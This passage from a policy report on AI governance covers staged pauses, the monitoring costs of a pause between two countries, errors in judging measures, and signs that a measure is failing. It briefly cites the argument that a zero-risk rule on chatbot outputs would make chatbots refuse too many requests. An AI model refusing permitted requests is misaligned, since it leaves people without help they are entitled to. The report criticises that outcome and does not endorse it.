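The pilot is valuable only if the government can act on what it learns. If Congress might refuse to adopt the limit a year later, the pilot beats committing today only when the chance of adoption is above about 71 percent. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal (2004), who argue that a staged decision counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited loss and a meaningful decision still to make. Simply waiting to see whether AI is dangerous fails the second condition, because the loss could be unlimited. An interim limit that keeps the hazard low during the wait comes closer to meeting it.

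Evidence can guide the later decision even if it is imprecise. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a system with a 20 percent risk and 73 percent for one with a 10 percent risk. Such tests can therefore identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom concludes that decision-makers should choose a policy that responds to test results rather than set a single launch date, and that the policy's value depends on whether they are willing to let the results change their plans.

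*Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (2013) describes models in which a company that waits for better information may lose the opportunity to a competitor. A state that waits may likewise lose its lead or its chance to reach an agreement.

*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates when that chance might run out for a pause between two countries. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Deterring such cheating takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. In the paper's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. An 18-month pause would end shortly before that point, but in a 24-month pause, cooperation would stop being worthwhile about five months before the end.

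Verified safety research by both countries would extend the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, a pause would be unsustainable from the start. These figures depend on invented national payoffs. They still support IFP's advice to "create option value" by having the United States and China prepare verification measures now, because cheaper monitoring gives negotiators more time later.

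### Common errors

People often make the mistake of comparing a real measure with an ideal one. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) calls this the "nirvana approach", the economist Harold Demsetz's term for finding a gap between reality and an ideal and concluding that reality is inefficient. People who do this assume that the alternative must be better, that it involves no trade-offs, or that people will behave better than they do. One of Zhang's examples is China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, whose list of prohibited outputs set a zero-risk standard. Zhang argues that this standard would make chatbots refuse too many requests.

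Both sides of the pause debate can make this mistake. Critics can reject a pause because some companies would cheat, without asking how much danger remains if nobody pauses. Supporters can assume that the regulator will never be late, mistaken or under political pressure. Zhang also thinks companies sometimes regulate themselves well, especially when users can see the improvement. Such self-regulation is a weak defence against dangers that arise during internal research, because users can't see them.

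A measure that resembles the target regime is not necessarily a step towards it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) illustrates this with race. In an ideally just society, race might play no part in decisions, but ignoring it isn't necessarily fair in a society with existing injustice. Similarly, if the target regime combines strict limits on research with inspectors, adopting the limits without the inspectors might just drive the research into secrecy.

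Evaluators can also misread a monthly limit. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower, at 8 percent, only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Giving each part of a path its own share of the credit is also misleading, because a part's effect depends on when it is introduced. In Gan's racing model, removing the competition for the commercial prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it comes first, but only 39 percent if it comes after making each lab count all the danger from its own research. A government that relied on one such figure and dropped the part that seemed less important could lose much more risk reduction than it expected.

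Finally, a period without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that a measure works. Suppose officials think it equally likely that their measure works as well as Path C or does nothing, as on Path A. After two years without a catastrophe, the probability that it works rises only from 50 to 58 percent, because even on Path A there is a 62 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for two years. Officials therefore need evidence of whether the measure works that appears much sooner.

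### Signs that a measure is failing

| Sign | Where to measure it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Releases bunched just before a cut-off | Developers' announcements and public databases of AI models | Several companies happened to finish models at once |
| Compute moved abroad | Export licences, company filings, cloud contracts and satellite images of data centres | Cheaper electricity or faster building permits |
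| Repeated extensions or postponements | Official journals and the reasons given in each amendment | Technical standards really are late |
| Capability research relabelled as safety or customer work | Compute records and auditors' checks of randomly chosen projects | Companies have expanded their safety teams |
| Evaluations that miss their deadlines | The testing agency's log of requests, replies and completion dates | The agency has too few staff |
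| Very few incident reports | Reports to regulators, compared with leaks and whistleblowers' accounts | Companies have had fewer incidents |

Each sign needs a comparison with normal behaviour. Suppose developers usually release six models a month. If they release 14 in the month before a cut-off and one in the month after, they have probably brought some releases forward. If they release 14 and then six, they may have had a busy month. Comparing them with developers that the rule doesn't cover provides another check, because a general boom should affect both groups.

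Winter and Bullock warn that overly strict rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Tracking new data centres would detect this slowly, because companies plan them years ahead. Companies can change their leases of existing foreign capacity within weeks, so inspectors should ask for those contracts first. They should also ask what the chips are used for, since serving foreign customers from a foreign data centre does not evade a limit on research.

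Extensions are a warning sign when the conditions for ending them are no closer to being met, for example when officials postpone a rule twice because the same technical standard is missing. A temporary pause can also become permanent if decision-makers think "not today" each time the launch date arrives, as Bostrom describes. Officials could guard against both problems by publishing, with every extension, what has changed since the last one and what still has to happen.

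Incident reports could be the most informative source, but only if companies know what to report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that one disputed definition determines how much developers must report under the Act. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a similar problem in the United States, where the definition of a reportable "critical" incident is still unsettled four years after the country passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Until regulators settle these terms, a low number of reports could mean either that companies are operating safely or that their lawyers read the definition narrowly.

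Officials should decide before a measure starts how they will respond to warning signs, because companies and politicians will later have reasons to explain them away. For instance, they could commit to bringing forward a cut-off if releases in any month are double the usual number, or to pausing new approvals if more than a fifth of evaluations miss their deadlines in two successive quarters. These thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary at first, but officials could revise them as they learned how much the figures normally vary.
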